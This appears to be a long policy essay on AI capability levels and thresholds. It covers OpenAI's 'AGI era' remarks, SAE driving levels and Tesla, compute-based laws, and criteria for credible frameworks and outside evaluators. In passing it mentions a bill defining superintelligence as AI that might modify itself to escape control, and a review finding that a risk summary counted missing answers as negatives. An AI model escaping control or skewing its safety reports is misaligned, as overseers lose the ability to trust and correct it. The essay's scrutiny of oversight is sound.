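Investors could easily see that news as good. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. The threshold for automated research therefore marks both a danger and progress towards the company's main commercial goal. Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company trying to go public, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company.

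### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." His other remarks were more cautious. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Axios, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

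A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) distinguishes Brockman's opinion from the position of the company, which was not officially calling Astra AGI.

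Before April, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel and could have cost Microsoft money. By September, Brockman could talk about an AGI era without starting that process. It is impossible to tell how much the change mattered, because Astra was a much stronger model than the ones Brockman had rated "70-80%" of the way to AGI in April. The old contract had also given OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early, but OpenAI had not done so.

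A September 6 summary by the news aggregator Kagi News (2026) left out the cautious parts of the statement. It reported that OpenAI had said Astra had crossed the AGI threshold, added the charter's definition, and mentioned that OpenAI was preparing for a possible $850 billion share sale. A reader would have concluded that OpenAI was claiming Astra could outperform people at most economically valuable work, which goes further than Brockman's quoted remarks.

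Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected reactions to OpenAI's claim. Jensen Huang, the head of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzles Brockman had cited as evidence, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh expected people to find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot.

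Walsh judged Astra by whether it matched all human cognitive abilities, which is a much higher standard than the charter's. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra against, so she did not believe it had achieved AGI. Her argument is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unsupported, but it is an equally good reason to reject a confident claim that Astra is not AGI.

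### How expectations can fulfil themselves

An unsupported claim about a technology can still affect its development. Researchers in the *sociology of expectations* study this effect. Harro van Lente, a founder of the field, described how promises turn into requirements. Engineers promise that a technology will reach some standard, funders and rivals start planning for it, and soon the engineers have to deliver because so many people are counting on them.

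Moore's law is a standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers later wrote shared roadmaps that assumed similarly steady progress. Equipment makers knew roughly when their customers would need tools for the next generation of chips, and each firm had good reason not to be late.

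*Performativity* is the broader idea that a description can help bring about what it describes. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie illustrated it with a 1973 formula for pricing stock options. Prices on the Chicago exchange at first differed considerably from those the formula gave, but they moved closer as traders used it to look for mispriced options. After the stock market crash of 1987, prices moved away from the formula again. MacKenzie used the term *counterperformativity* for cases where using a description makes it less accurate.

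OpenAI's levels could help bring about the progress they describe, as Moore's law did. If software companies prepared their products for AI agents because OpenAI had listed agents two stages ahead, then the list helped agents to succeed. But Moore's law gave engineers a numerical target and a date, and the five levels included neither, so they gave suppliers much less guidance on what to build or when.

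Capability thresholds are meant to help prevent the harms they describe. A developer might describe how a model could help someone make a weapon, then install safeguards against it. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the danger may never have been real.

Publishing a forecast can help it come true, an effect called performativity, but its later success does not make an earlier classification correct. Suppose OpenAI's announcement in July 2024 that it was close to level 2 attracted money and staff that helped it build better reasoning models. Those models would not show that its systems in July were already close to human-level reasoning.

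### Whether levels moved investors or the public

The AGI clause is good evidence that a capability label can have financial consequences, because a contract explicitly linked the two. There is much weaker evidence that progress levels changed what investors or the public believed. OpenAI intended to show the levels to investors, and journalists wrote about them, but we can't tell from this whether anyone invested more or changed their mind about AI.

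The effect of a label is hard to separate from the effect of a product. Brockman announced the AGI era on the day OpenAI released Astra, so a customer who became more optimistic that week may have been responding to either. When Bloomberg published the levels in 2024, OpenAI had no public share price that could have shown how investors reacted.

The effect of revenue on a company's value is easier to observe. When Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, Mowshowitz considered the growth disappointing and noted that prediction markets implied a fall of about 4% in the company's value. Even a large movement after Anthropic's amendment of November 10 would be difficult to interpret, because Anthropic had published the system card for a new model the day before.

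Researchers could test whether capability levels affect investment decisions and public expectations by showing two randomly chosen groups the same test results for a model and telling only one group that the developer calls it a "level 3 Agent". They could ask everyone whether they would invest, or how soon they expect AI to do their job. If the label raised the share of people willing to invest from 50% to 55%, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could add a third group that saw a meaningless label, to find out whether people respond to the definition or merely to the number.

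### The argument that levels are marketing

Axios suspected in 2024 that the levels were a new form of hand-waving, and Siegler now calls AGI itself a marketing term. The argument that progress levels are marketing can be set out in five steps:

1. A developer benefits when investors, customers and recruits believe that it is close to a major advance.
2. Announcing a level encourages this belief.
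3. The developer writes the definitions, chooses the evidence and picks the date of the announcement, and outsiders cannot show that the level is wrong.
4. When a company benefits from a claim that nobody can check, the benefit is the best explanation of why it makes the claim.
5. Progress levels are therefore marketing.

The first premise has good support. In a report for the AI Now Institute, the journalist Brian Merchant argues that OpenAI began without a planned business model and pointed the public, partners and investors to its pursuit of AGI instead. AI companies now have large revenues, but investors in a company like Anthropic still have to believe that its future will be much bigger than its present. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

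The second premise is plausible but uncertain, for the reasons already given. An announcement can also put people off. Siegler thought declaring AGI when nothing would change overnight distracted from real progress and would not help with the growing backlash against AI. Goldman observed that being close to level 2 makes a company look competitive without alarming anyone, which suggests that a modest level might be better publicity than a high one.

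The third premise fits OpenAI's five levels, which have no published tests. It fits Google DeepMind's levels less well, because outsiders who agreed on the tasks and the meaning of "most" could run the comparison themselves. It also fits OpenAI's research goals less well, because the company published some unflattering results.

The fourth premise is the weakest. People often sincerely make vague claims that benefit them. OpenAI first presented its levels to its own staff, who needed to know where the company was heading, and a list can serve as both a plan and an advertisement. Information Age reports that Altman recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". He was talking about the word AGI, which the levels were meant to replace with something more specific when he presented them in January 2025, so the remark is not an admission that the levels are marketing.

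The conclusion about motives therefore doesn't follow. But a level with no decision rule can still serve as marketing, whatever its author intended, because the developer can announce that it has been reached whenever that would be useful.

A different objection is that the people accused of hype have been roughly right. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd put the figure at $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath,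 a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Todd's results count strongly against the claim that company leaders greatly exaggerated the pace of progress. Those leaders did have advantages over other forecasters, since they could see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones. The results are weaker evidence about the levels, because anyone can compare revenue and benchmark scores with a forecast, but nobody can score a prediction that a company will reach "Innovators" until someone decides what would count. An executive can therefore be right that AI will improve very quickly without having good grounds for saying which level it has reached.

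## Policy and law

A law on advanced AI has to say which systems it covers, and a shared set of levels looks like a convenient way to do that. Morris and colleagues hoped that their Levels of AGI would give policymakers and regulators clear criteria. They also suggested that the documentation for each leading model should show its mixture of levels, so that officials could see its strengths and weaknesses. Their precedent was a set of six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering association, had published and governments had used.

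### What the SAE levels classify

The SAE levels describe how a person and a car divide the work of driving. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the first version from 2014, sets out who does what:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system cannot cope | Driving conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
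| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Some |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Some |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Driver | Some |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Some |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | All that a human driver could manage |

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current version, sets a vehicle's level by the roles its designers intended for the driver and the system, whatever either actually does. None of the columns shows how well the car drives. A shuttle that can only drive slowly around a university campus is at level 4 if it never needs a person to take over, while a car that can steer itself across a continent is at level 2 if its driver has to watch the road all the way, even if it drives far better.

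An SAE driving-automation level applies to the feature in use, so one car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 4 while parking itself. According to SAE's 2014 summary, the levels are "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal" and imply no particular order in which products will reach the market.

SAE's definition of a level 5 self-driving car requires only that the car can drive wherever and whenever a person could. A car that drove only as well as an average person would qualify if it never needed help. Morris and colleagues nevertheless expected a level 5 car to count as Exceptional or Superhuman narrow AI on their own grid, which would put it at least in the top 1% of skilled drivers.

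### How regulators took them up

In 2016 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, adopted SAE's definitions in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. Several sets of levels were already in use, including NHTSA's own from 2013, which some people in the industry and the press had mistaken for a rival or joint standard, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The United Nations has also adopted the SAE levels, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. Morris and colleagues were right on this point, because officials and engineers who had used different terms now had one set.

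NHTSA drew its main line between levels 2 and 3, where responsibility for monitoring the road passes from the driver to the system. This is a natural place for a legal distinction because that responsibility affects who should answer for a mistake. However, the policy was guidance. Each manufacturer decided its own system's level, and if NHTSA disagreed, it would "advise the manufacturer".

SAE revised the levels in 2021 through a joint working group with the International Organization for Standardization (Open Road Law Blog, *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems*, 2021). *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, says that the standard began as a set of common terms for engineers and later dealt more with the people in the car.

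### Tesla and the limits of level 2

Tesla's testing of Full Self-Driving showed the weakness of letting companies classify their own systems. Tesla began testing the system on public roads with selected customers at the wheel, and classified it as level 2, which kept it outside the rules for testing autonomous vehicles. Widen and Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argued that the system's actual capabilities put it at level 3 or 4. If so, Tesla's use of customers as testers was illegal.

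Tesla argued that its system was level 2 because the driver had to supervise it. The company told customers to pay constant attention and be ready to act immediately. But a commentary from the law and technology centre Stanford CIS (2021) pointed out that California law requires nearly the same of people who test autonomous vehicles. A driver's duty to pay attention therefore can't show whether a car has a finished assistance feature or an unfinished autonomous one. The SAE levels depend on what the designers intend, and the company is the best source on its own intentions.

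Buyers saw product names rather than levels. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reported on a survey of 2,005 American drivers, each asked about two randomly chosen systems out of five, all at level 2. According to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, the survey gave the systems' names but not their makers', and 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% for "ProPilot Assist" and 27% for "Super Cruise". Because the names were assigned at random, this is good evidence that a name alone can change what people believe a machine can do, but no comparable evidence exists for the names of AI levels.

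Explaining the levels to the public has been difficult. SAE redrew its chart in 2019 to make it clearer to consumers (SAE International's *SAE Updates J3016 Automated Driving Graphic* (2019)). Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) criticised researchers for testing drivers on engineers' vocabulary. The researchers had asked drivers what "fully automated, self-driving vehicle" meant and marked their answers against the SAE definitions.

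California eventually acted against Tesla over its marketing language rather than the driving-automation level of its cars. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla's marketing had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly, and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars. Tesla avoided the suspension by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). The remedy came well over four years after the disputed advertising began in May 2021.

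Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not mention the SAE levels, according to the law firm CMS. Instead, a government minister decides which features qualify as "self-driving". The safety principles under the Act must aim for automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" (39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). The SAE levels include no such performance standard. The Act also reserves certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles and makes misusing them an offence, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?*.

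### What carries over to AI

The SAE levels are a better precedent for Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale, which runs from "Tool" to "Agent", than for their capability levels. The SAE levels and the autonomy scale both describe how people and machines share a task in a particular use. One customer can use a language model as a consultant while another uses the same model as an agent. A regulator could sensibly require a person to approve an AI agent's payments without knowing whether the underlying model was rated Competent or Expert.

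Stating the conditions in which a level applies, as SAE does, would also be useful, because an AI agent may work reliably in a software company's test environment but perform very badly in a hospital's records system. It would also help to have a standing committee, independent of any one developer, that issues numbered revisions.

Capability levels are harder to use in law than driving automation levels, because engineers broadly agree on the parts of driving, while "most cognitive tasks" has no agreed list. Capability levels also don't specify whether a person or the system is responsible for monitoring the work, which is the distinction NHTSA drew between driving levels 2 and 3. Car makers gained from claiming a low level when a high one brought regulatory supervision, but they also gained from marketing that suggested a high one. AI developers could face the same incentives if a law attached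 duties to "Expert AGI".

Even a purely descriptive scale can favour some policies over others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research by Debbie Hopkins and Tim Schwanen, who found that the SAE levels promote a single, expert-led vision of automated transport and help remove obstacles to it. The highest SAE level is a driverless car, so the scale offers little help to a city that would rather invest in buses.

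### Computing power as a trigger

The main AI laws begin with the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. They do not use Google DeepMind's levels or OpenAI's five levels.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's law closely and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

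A common rule of thumb shows what these numbers mean. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore takes:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

That is just over the European line and about an eighth of the way to the Californian one.

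Computing power is a true measurement on a ratio scale, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. But it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, which violates the first of Morris and colleagues' principles. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that needed 4 × 10^25 operations today would need 10^25 in two years. The European presumption would then no longer apply to it, even though its abilities would be the same.

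The AI Act has some protection against this. Its underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. But because the most advanced models keep improving, a model that qualified two years ago might not qualify on its capabilities today, even if it is just as dangerous.

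### How a developer's threshold gains legal weight

Computing power decides who has duties. For the question of which abilities are dangerous, the laws turn to the developers' own frameworks.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Developers that sign the Code write one, follow it and give it to the Commission's AI Office | Large developers write, publish and follow one | Much the same as California |
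| Who enforces | The Commission | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers define their own thresholds, which may have several tiers, for judging whether a model has abilities that could pose such a risk. The law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. In California, a company that breaks a promise such as "we will not release a model with ability X without safeguard Y" could now be fined, whereas before it risked only its reputation.

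A developer can still change the commitments in its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic made a last-minute change to its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, before the law took effect. The law would have required the company to explain a material change of that kind but would not have prevented it.

A legal duty to follow one's own framework also gives developers a reason to keep it vague, because a more scientific framework, with measurable thresholds, is legally riskier to publish. Suppose one company promises safeguards if a model scores above 80% on a named test, and another promises them if a model gives "significant" help to weapon makers. If both models score 85% and both companies do nothing, a prosecutor can prove the first breach with the test score. To prove the second, the prosecutor must show that no reasonable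 person could have judged the help insignificant. SB 53 makes this harder still by excusing statements about risk that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to define "measurable" tiers of risk based on what models can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, which leaves room on the scale for more capable models. The Code requires less public disclosure than California does. The AI Office receives the full framework, but the public may see only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

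### When a regulator disagrees

Suppose a developer declares that its new model is below its threshold for biological weapons, and a regulator's experts think it is above.

In California, the attorney general could sue if a company ignored its framework or made a misleading statement about the risk from its model. The state could not replace the company's threshold with a stricter one or order the company to retest the model. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue.

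The European Commission has stronger powers, which it has been able to use since August 2, 2026. It can:

1. Demand documents and information from the developer.
2. Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or, if necessary, to the source code.
3. Require the developer to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has found.
4. Restrict the model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

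The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses access. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission does not have to prove that the developer misapplied its own level, because the Act requires the developer to adequately assess and reduce the risk.

This settles who makes the final decision, subject to appeal to the EU's court, but it doesn't make the measurement easier. The Commission's experts would have to rely on the same saturated tests and slow laboratory trials as Anthropic, and they would know less about how the developer had trained the model. They may have to require safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.

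### AGI in official documents

Official documents occasionally mention AGI, but few attach legal consequences to it. Britain's 2021 National AI Strategy said the government took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. In April 2023 China's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and Beijing's city government issued measures to support it the next month. The Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious goal, so officials can use it to justify spending without committing to a particular kind of system.

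The first recommendation in the 2024 report of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was to acquire AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The report described AGI both as at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. A system as able as an ordinary professional could meet the first description but not the second, so Congress could not have told from the report when the programme had succeeded.

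The US defence authorisation act for 2026 created a committee to study advanced AI, including technology that could lead to AGI. A loose definition of AGI does little harm here, because a committee can study it before anyone has defined it precisely.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, bases developers' duty to submit their systems for testing on computing power rather than on capability, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Testing would include monitoring for "artificial superintelligence", which the bill defines as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains and might modify itself to escape control.

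Numbered progress levels are even rarer. The OECD's indicators are the clearest official example, and they describe AI but impose no duties. None of the laws or bills described here bases a duty on a progress level. Such a duty would be hard to enforce because a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a system had reached the level.

### Who sets the definition

Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets a definition also decides when its consequences begin. A government that adopts a foreign company's threshold accepts the company's judgement about which risks matter, and the company's later revisions may change the effect of the government's rules without a vote. Aguilera Briones calls the ability to resist this *definitional sovereignty*. A state has this sovereignty if it can contest an imported definition, certify for itself whether a system meets the definition,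 and revise the definition through a process accountable to its own public.

The worry is greatest for countries that import most of their AI. Nineteen Latin American countries produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI, according to figures that Aguilera Briones cites. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their AGI clause between themselves, but a country that had written their definition into its rules would have had no say in the change.

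Separating the three powers makes the existing rules easier to compare:

| Rule | Who wrote it | Who applies it to a system | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE levels, as NHTSA used them in 2016 | SAE | The car maker | SAE |
| "Self-driving" in Britain | Parliament | A government minister | Parliament |
| The EU's computing-power line | EU legislators | The developer, which must notify the Commission | The Commission, unless EU legislators object |
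| A capability threshold under SB 53 | The developer | The developer | The developer, with published reasons |

The Tesla dispute shows that defining levels is only part of the power over them. SAE wrote the levels, but Tesla decided which one applied to its cars. California's law leaves all three powers over capability thresholds with the developer, although the state defines catastrophic risk and can punish a company for ignoring its own rules. Aguilera Briones also finds that developers differ. For example, Anthropic aims for outside review, while OpenAI keeps verification internal.

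The case for letting developers set thresholds is that they know the models best. They can test a model months before release, with its safety training removed, and they employ many of the people who understand how to get the most out of it. They can also correct a bad threshold quickly. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice within months of writing it, and a legislature would have struggled to revise it that quickly. A threshold written into a statute in 2023 might now require safeguards against chatbots without covering agents.

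These are good reasons for developers to run tests and propose thresholds, but weaker reasons for them to decide alone whether a threshold is strict enough. That decision depends on how much risk the public should bear, and access to a model gives nobody special authority on that question. A law can also compel developers to give access, as the AI Act does. Developers' expertise has not produced agreement so far, and Anthropic itself concluded that its thresholds had failed to create a consensus about when to act.

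Another objection is that shared definitions are useful even if someone else writes them. They let countries recognise one another's tests and save small states from having to write their own. Aguilera Briones accepts this and asks only that a state be able to examine a common standard and decline a revision. Developing that ability costs a country far less than building its own leading models.

A country's analysts can dispute a definition, but to dispute a model's rating they also need access to the model. A developer might leave a small market rather than grant that access. The EU can insist on it because few companies would give up their European customers. Mexico would have a better chance of getting access if it negotiated jointly with its neighbours, or arranged to see the results of evaluations a larger regulator had already done.

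## What would make a framework credible

A country that disputes a developer's rating needs access to the model and a public rule to check the rating against. NASA's technology readiness levels, which it began developing in the 1970s, are an example of such rules. They rate how close a technology is to working in space, and each level requires a particular kind of evidence.

### NASA's technology readiness levels

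There are nine levels. These five show how the required evidence becomes more demanding:

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 3 | Experiments and analysis show that the idea can work |
| 4 | Basic components work in a laboratory |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions, on the ground or in space |
| 7 | A prototype works in space |
| 9 | The finished system has worked on a real mission |

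An engineer who says that a sensor is at level 6 on NASA's scale must be able to show the results of the prototype test. OpenAI's definition of an Agent includes no similar requirement. NASA also ties each rating to a particular use. If engineers put a proven instrument into a new design for a different environment, it drops back to level 5 until they have tested it there. An AI agent rated on English contracts could likewise lose its level when a law firm wants to use it on Japanese ones.

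There is some evidence that the levels predict results. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that weapons programmes that started with mature technologies exceeded their first estimates of development costs by about 5% on average, compared with about 35% for those that started with immature ones. Careful managers may both wait for mature technology and budget well, so the levels may not explain the difference, but a scale doesn't have to explain results to be useful for predicting them.

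The levels also have well-known weaknesses. In 2015 Alison Olechowski, Steven Eppinger and Nitin Joglekar interviewed staff at seven organisations that used them and identified 15 challenges. For example, ratings were partly subjective, and parts that were ready separately could still fail when engineers connected them. The scale is ordinal, so it doesn't show how much work the next level will take. It rates maturity, not quality, so a mediocre old sensor can rank above an excellent new one. AI developers could copy the way NASA ties levels to evidence, but they would still need their own way of measuring capability.

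### Nine criteria

| Criterion | Reason | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated construct and use | A level can suit one use and mislead in another | Can a reader tell which claims the level does not support? |
| 2. Tasks, pass marks and decision rule fixed in advance | A developer could otherwise choose them to suit the result | Compare the result with a dated copy of the rule |
| 3. Evidence that the levels are ordered | A higher number should mean more of the property | Try systems on every level and apply Guttman's test |
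| 4. Agreement between independent raters | The level should not depend on who assigns it | Give two teams the same evidence and compare their answers |
| 5. Defined human baseline, where levels refer to people | "Human-level" could mean a novice or an expert | Look for the group, its size, its tools and its scores |
| 6. Reported uncertainty | A score near the cut-off may not settle the level | Look for a range, and for "undetermined" as a possible result |
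| 7. Prediction outside the test | People use levels to make decisions about real work and real risks | Predict results on new work, then check them |
| 8. Certification by a party with no stake | Developers benefit from some ratings more than others | Find out who appoints, pays and can overrule the certifier |
| 9. Public rules for revision that preserve old ratings | A model can seem to improve because the scale has changed | Rate an old model under both versions |

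The second criterion must specify the number of attempts as well as the pass mark. Suppose a level requires 75 correct answers out of 100, and a model's true success rate is 72%. The model has about a 29% chance of passing on one attempt. If the developer tests it on five fresh sets of questions and reports only the best result, the chance rises to about 82%.

Agreement between raters can also look better than it is. Suppose two teams each judge 20 models against a threshold, and each puts 16 below it and four above. If they agree on 16 of the models, that is 80%, but they would agree on 68% by chance. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

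kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two teams agree much less than the 80% suggests.

Raters can reach the same verdict while disagreeing about the evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

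### When the right answer is "undetermined"

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether AI progress has doubled in speed, which shows why the sixth criterion matters. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on a benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

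A simple rule would be to call the threshold crossed if the whole range is above 2, not crossed if the whole range is below 2, and undetermined otherwise. Under this rule, the result is undetermined. Anthropic's public report in August instead put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

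Developers could abuse an "undetermined" result by running tests too small to be conclusive. The rule should therefore set a minimum precision. For example, estimating a success rate of about 75% to within 3 percentage points takes about 800 questions.

### DAF-AGI

Aguilera Briones' DAF-AGI, published in June 2026, applies a similar set of criteria to definitions of AGI. It gives each definition a score of low, partial or high, with a written reason, on five questions:

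1. Can the definition be turned into a test whose result competent people would accept?
2. Does it require breadth across areas chosen in advance?
3. Is it clear whether the system has to act autonomously?
4. Does it specify what the system will be compared with?
5. Will the same rule mean the same thing in later years?

| Definition | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
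| Better than people at a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| A Definition of AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| François Chollet's definition, tested by the ARC-AGI puzzles | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones marks the Levels of AGI framework down on testability because it describes a future benchmark but does not supply one. The framework gets only a partial score on stability because it has no procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmark.

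A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who can revise it. Aguilera Briones does not score the audit or add up the five scores, because a single total could hide a conflict of interest behind technical strengths.

Aguilera Briones tried the method on the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the first definition in the table could support the claim, and only if everyone accepted the chosen tasks.

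Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and applied them without an independent check. At least one score is open to challenge. The charter gets only "partial" for breadth because whoever applies it chooses the occupations. Morris and colleagues also left the choice of tasks for later, so a second scorer could reasonably give the Levels of AGI "partial" too.

DAF-AGI also leaves out some of the nine criteria, such as agreement between raters of AI systems and prediction of real performance. These criteria test a measurement in use, whereas DAF-AGI assesses definitions.

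### Different standards for a trigger

Aguilera Briones designed DAF-AGI to settle public disputes about whether a system is AGI, and accepts that a definition meant to trigger protection should tolerate more false alarms. Capability thresholds are meant to trigger protection, so several of the criteria should be adapted for them.

A single threshold needs a comparison between what attackers can do with the model and what they can do without it. It doesn't need evidence that levels are ordered, and it usually doesn't need a human baseline like "the median skilled adult".

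A capability measurement can end as "undetermined", but a framework that uses it to trigger safeguards has to specify what happens then. If missing a danger would be much worse than taking a needless precaution, an undetermined result should bring the safeguards into force. Tests for a dangerous ability should also report the best of five results, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, although doing so would exaggerate a level meant to measure progress.

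A framework's predictions are harder to check, because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a threshold was set correctly. Developers can instead check smaller predictions, such as the prediction that a model that passes a cybersecurity test can find unknown flaws in real software.

Certification and revision should make it easier to add protection than to remove it. A developer should be able to declare a model dangerous or tighten a threshold on its own, but should need outside confirmation to declare a model safe or loosen a threshold. Triggers and measurements both need a stated use and rules fixed in advance, because vagueness makes either one less useful.

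### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing of AI models has largely been voluntary. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six people, who were given company equipment and workspace. METR had been studying the speed of Anthropic's research since August. By the end of October, its staff had held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the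 use of AI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. When it announced the arrangement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

METR saw much more of the evidence than the public did. It freely shared its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

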